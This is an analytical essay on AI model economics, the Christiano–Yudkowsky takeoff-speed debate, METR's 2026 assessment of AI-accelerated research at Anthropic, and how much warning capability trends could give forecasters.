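Cheaper models reduce their developer's revenue unless customers use them more. After a 40% reduction in the cost per task, customers must run 67% more tasks to spend as much as before, and after a 25% reduction, 33% more. Anthropic estimates that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* indicates that Opus 5.5 came out in late September, after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so it can have contributed little to that loss. Anthropic's willingness to accept such losses suggests that it expected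 higher usage later or feared losing customers to cheaper rivals.

Model versions sell for only a short time. According to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*, versions released between April and September 2026 brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. A conventional software company can sell a product for years after paying to develop it, whereas Anthropic has to keep replacing what it sells, so some of its R&D spending is more like an ordinary running cost. As an illustration, OnlyCFO counts half of R&D as a cost of serving customers, a share it calls arbitrary, which lowers Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026 from 85% to about 55.5%.

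The 80% figure fits a market in which the most capable model has typically kept its lead for only about seven weeks. A company that put all its researchers on a two-year project would have little new to sell in the meantime. But the figure doesn't prove that customers would have left without the new versions, since many move to the latest model because it is the default or costs less for the same work.

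Google has released models even faster. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Its main attraction was value for money, since as a coding agent it performed about as well as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at roughly half the cost per task.

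Frequent releases can still include large improvements. Three weeks before Neon, Google gave selected users access to Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, and took first place on the index. The four models may also share much of their development, because a company can run one large research programme and sell the results in several sizes and at several prices. Four releases in seven weeks could therefore come from four small projects or from one very large one that began long before.

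## Will competition keep AI progress gradual?

Google released four models in seven weeks, and competition seems to have split its progress into these small steps. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and the economist Robin Hanson have argued that progress should stay gradual even as AI becomes far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks progress could end in a sudden leap. AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, which could make progress extremely fast without any single jump.

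### Why a weaker version should come first

Futurists call the transition from modestly useful AI to AI that transforms the world a takeoff. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that it will probably be gradual. The argument has four steps:

1. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody usually builds the worse version first.
2. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would still transform the economy and military power almost as much.
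3. Companies and investors can see that value coming, so they put money into whatever works and leave few easy improvements for a latecomer.
4. The world should therefore change a great deal before the most capable AI exists.

Gradual AI progress can still be fast. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year. At 3%, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes 23 years. Christiano's slow takeoff would bring the fastest economic growth in history, and it would begin while AI was still well short of its eventual power.

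Competition matters most in the third step. If ten companies are trying to build the same thing, one of them will probably sell a version as soon as it is useful. This happened with reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview when it was only slightly better than conventional models, and DeepSeek offered a cheap rival about six weeks after OpenAI released the full o1.

The first two steps of the argument are weaker where partial success is worth nothing. An aeroplane that could fly only halfway across the Atlantic was useless for crossing it, so the transatlantic record jumped even though aircraft had improved steadily.

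Hanson reached a similar conclusion in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, arguing that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances. Hanson thought a capable AI would need many different parts, so one team was unlikely to make enough of those advances alone to outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson also expected the first such AIs to be uploaded human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that this looks less likely now that machine learning has progressed so much faster than brain uploading. This weakens Hanson's prediction about what form AI would take more than the argument about small innovations.

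The evidence on that argument is mixed. Two large ideas may explain most of the gains in training efficiency since 2012, but their benefits arrived gradually. Small changes also broke the NanoGPT training record dozens of times.

### How could progress still end in a leap?

In written exchanges in 2021, Yudkowsky replied to Christiano partly by arguing that investors notice less than Christiano assumes. They may be good at valuing a method that many people understand, but they can ignore one that looks unpromising until somebody makes it work. Good projects can also go unfunded even when the need for them is obvious. For example, drug companies have left promising cancer treatments untested because the trials would take too long.

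A neglected idea can have a much bigger effect if researchers discover it late. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage had reached about 350-fold by 2023. If researchers had discovered it only that year, they would have immediately gained about as much as they get from four years of growth in training compute.

Christiano's argument implies that a very valuable idea is unlikely to go unnoticed for long in a field with so much money. The argument is more convincing now that companies spend billions of dollars a year on experiments. But small experiments can still miss an idea whose benefits appear only at large scale.

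Yudkowsky's other main reply was that a smooth change can have an abrupt effect when it crosses a threshold. He has long used the example of a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron triggers an average of k more. If k is 0.99, a reaction that starts with a million neutrons has only about 43 left after a thousand generations. If k is 1.01, it has about 21 billion. Slowly withdrawing a control rod could cause this difference by raising k only 2%.

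Yudkowsky sees the evolution of human intelligence as a similar case. Human and chimpanzee brains are much alike, but only humans have built cities and rockets. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for technological ability. Being slightly better at science gave an ape no advantage, so the ability could appear as a by-product and then grow quickly. AI developers, however, test for useful abilities and work on them directly. Christiano's argument is good for programming, which companies measure constantly, but weaker for abilities that nobody is trying to sell.

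### What would count against each side?

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their 2021 exchange looking for something to bet on. This was difficult because Yudkowsky's view is mainly about the last stage before extremely capable AI, and allows for many years of smooth trends before it. Christiano's view implies more about those years. It rules out large jumps in areas where many people are already investing heavily.

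They disagreed about whether past systems had made such jumps. One case was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the size of the jump, and that Go programs could improve so quickly because few people had been investing in them. Yudkowsky also pointed to EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned Atari games from about two hours of play. He said this result, if true, would falsify Christiano's view, because DeepMind had already put substantial effort into the same problem. However, EfficientZero did not lead to a leap in general AI, and developers have since made most of their progress with large language models.

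Christiano and Yudkowsky were able to give odds on one event, an AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano thought the chance was about 8%, and Yudkowsky thought it was at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. This is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, since he had given the outcome twice the probability. It shows that AI's mathematical ability rose faster than Christiano expected, but it doesn't show that the rise came in a sudden jump.

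If world output doubled over four years, that would count against Yudkowsky, who expects regulation and slow adoption to hold back the economy even as AI becomes very capable. Christiano's view would be weakened if AI became extremely capable without such a doubling first. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has grown as quickly as Christiano's view would suggest, but at an annual rate of about $120 billion, roughly a thousandth of world output, it is still far too small to settle the question.

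Capability trends have so far fit Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. Epoch AI found only a modest jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by faster progress. But Yudkowsky's view is also compatible with smooth progress at this stage, so the evidence does little to rule out a leap later.

### A feedback loop without a jump

If AI helps researchers work faster, they will build the next model sooner, and that model can speed them up further. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, although some writers reserve the term for AI that designs its successors without human help. Christiano's essay treats the ability to improve AI like any other capability. AI should be mediocre at it before it is very good, so research should speed up gradually.

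A gradual speed-up can still become extreme. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before.

| Doubling | Time it takes (months) | Total time (months) | Total time at a constant pace (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12 |
| 2nd | 9.6 | 21.6 | 24 |
| 3rd | 7.7 | 29.3 | 36 |
| 5th | 4.9 | 40.3 | 60 |
| 10th | 1.6 | 53.6 | 120 |
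| 20th | 0.2 | 59.3 | 240 |

After 54 months, capability has grown about a thousandfold and is five and a half years ahead of the original pace. Yet no single step is much of a surprise to a forecaster who keeps updating the trend. The second doubling arrives 2.4 months earlier than the first would suggest, and the tenth only 12 days earlier than the ninth would suggest. The total time approaches but never reaches this limit:

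limit = first doubling time / (1 − r) = 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

Here r is the time each doubling takes as a fraction of the time the previous one took. Capability can't double infinitely many times in five years, so a shortage of chips, electricity or time for experiments would have to break the pattern first.

The example assumes that research speeds up faster than it gets harder. If each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast but the next doubling takes 1.2 times as much work, r is 1.2 / 1.5, or 0.8. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, the pace stays constant, and if it takes 1.8 times as much, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which automated research could compress many years of progress into months.

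Feedback could also weaken the competition that keeps companies close together. A company that keeps its best model for its own staff has a research tool its rivals can't buy. If it improves twice as fast as an equally advanced rival, after twelve months it will be ahead by a year of the rival's progress. Rivals can narrow the gap by copying, so its size depends heavily on how long companies keep their best models to themselves.

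### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest any outside study has come to measuring this feedback. METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). According to thezvi, the data covered algorithms, staff numbers and training compute as well as benchmark scores. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, and the full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic's redactions.

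The 1.9-fold speed-up comes from Anthropic's own capability index. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

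Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report two other reasons for caution. The faster pace may apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, making its recent gains look larger. Infobae adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR thinks its figure could turn out too low if AI takes over more research tasks.

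METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If that means 80% of the extra progress, then without AI's help Anthropic would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He defended the redactions partly by saying that the redacted details could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If Anthropic can keep its methods secret, its rivals will find it harder to keep up than Christiano's and Hanson's arguments suggest.

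The acceleration could also combine a jump with a faster trend. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fit quite well. With so few models in the data, a jump is hard to distinguish from a change of slope. Both versions include faster progress after Mythos, which matters more for forecasts than whether there was a jump.

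METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would stop progress in the next twelve months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### How much faster are the researchers?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress may require speeding up researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the unredacted report.

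Capability grows through both better methods and more training compute. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in compute, better methods must contribute three units, so progress in methods has to triple. Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments are equally important:

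progress in methods = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute doesn't change, tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and estimates four to nine times as much. Labour must then keep growing, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final estimate is about ten times as much.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual speed-ups don't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

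The match also depends heavily on Cotra's formula. Tripling progress would take only about five times as much labour if labour's exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, but 39 times as much if it were 0.3. Cotra's calculation therefore makes a large speed-up plausible, but can't show that the polls are right.

Other estimates are lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, published before the Mythos announcement, suggests that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers from the same figure that researchers' total output at least doubled, though others at METR disagree. In a discussion of the note, one reader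 objected that faster coding lets a team test more product ideas but doesn't make it better at finding good ones.

Humans still matter a great deal. Anthropic's staff mostly use AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had already moved its forecasts for automation earlier before METR's assessment. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

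The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, goes further. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast does not independently confirm that progress has accelerated.

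Not all AI researchers expect such rapid change. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The researchers broadly expected AI to turn gradually from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would follow. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies. The interviews took place just before the acceleration that METR measured, so some may have changed their minds.

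Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect a slower transformation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

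Kapoor and colleagues hold a view close to Yudkowsky's, that institutions will slow AI's effects on the economy, but they draw a very different conclusion. Yudkowsky fears that AI could become dangerous while the economy still looks normal, whereas Kapoor and colleagues see time to reform institutions and make society more resilient. Which conclusion is right depends mainly on whether very capable AI would still need those institutions to have large effects.

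### How much warning would a trend give?

A forecaster who accepts Christiano's or Hanson's argument should extend existing trends and look for weaker versions of the capability in question. On either argument, AI should sell well as an assistant for a job before it does that job alone. Revenue and investment are useful signs too.

If AI is speeding up its own development, the same trend gives less and less warning. Suppose a government wants to act when a dangerous capability is three doublings away. It would have three years at a steady one doubling a year, but about six months if doublings speed up as in the table and the capability arrives at the tenth.

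Public data also arrive late. One model that METR studied had finished training in July and was still unreleased in early November. A three-month delay would use up half of the six-month warning.

The forecaster also has to estimate how quickly the doubling time is shrinking, which is hard with few data points. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last instead of 20%, the first three would take 32.5 months instead of 29.3, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. But the limit would be 120 months instead of 60. A range of possible dates therefore reflects this uncertainty better than a single curve, and the forecaster should revise it after every major release.

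Experts who followed these trends closely were still surprised in 2026, by a faster rate of progress rather than a sudden jump. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress that year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

Even a threshold set in advance doesn't guarantee a clear warning. Cotra describes Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. As Rodriguez notes, Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic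 that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think forecasters should predict AI's capabilities and their effects separately. Benchmarks may give years of warning before a technology changes an industry, because companies must first reorganise their work and regulators must approve the technology. Adoption and performance on open-ended work would be better predictors of those changes than another record on a mathematics benchmark.

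A forecaster who takes Yudkowsky's thresholds seriously can't rely on a smooth trend in overall capability, and should prepare before there is clear evidence of danger. But thresholds can sometimes be predicted by measuring the right quantity. Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor layer by layer in 1942, measured the neutrons as it grew, and predicted which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. A similar measurement for automated AI research would compare how much each doubling of capability speeds up research with how much more work the next doubling takes. Outsiders can't make that comparison for Anthropic, because the company redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.
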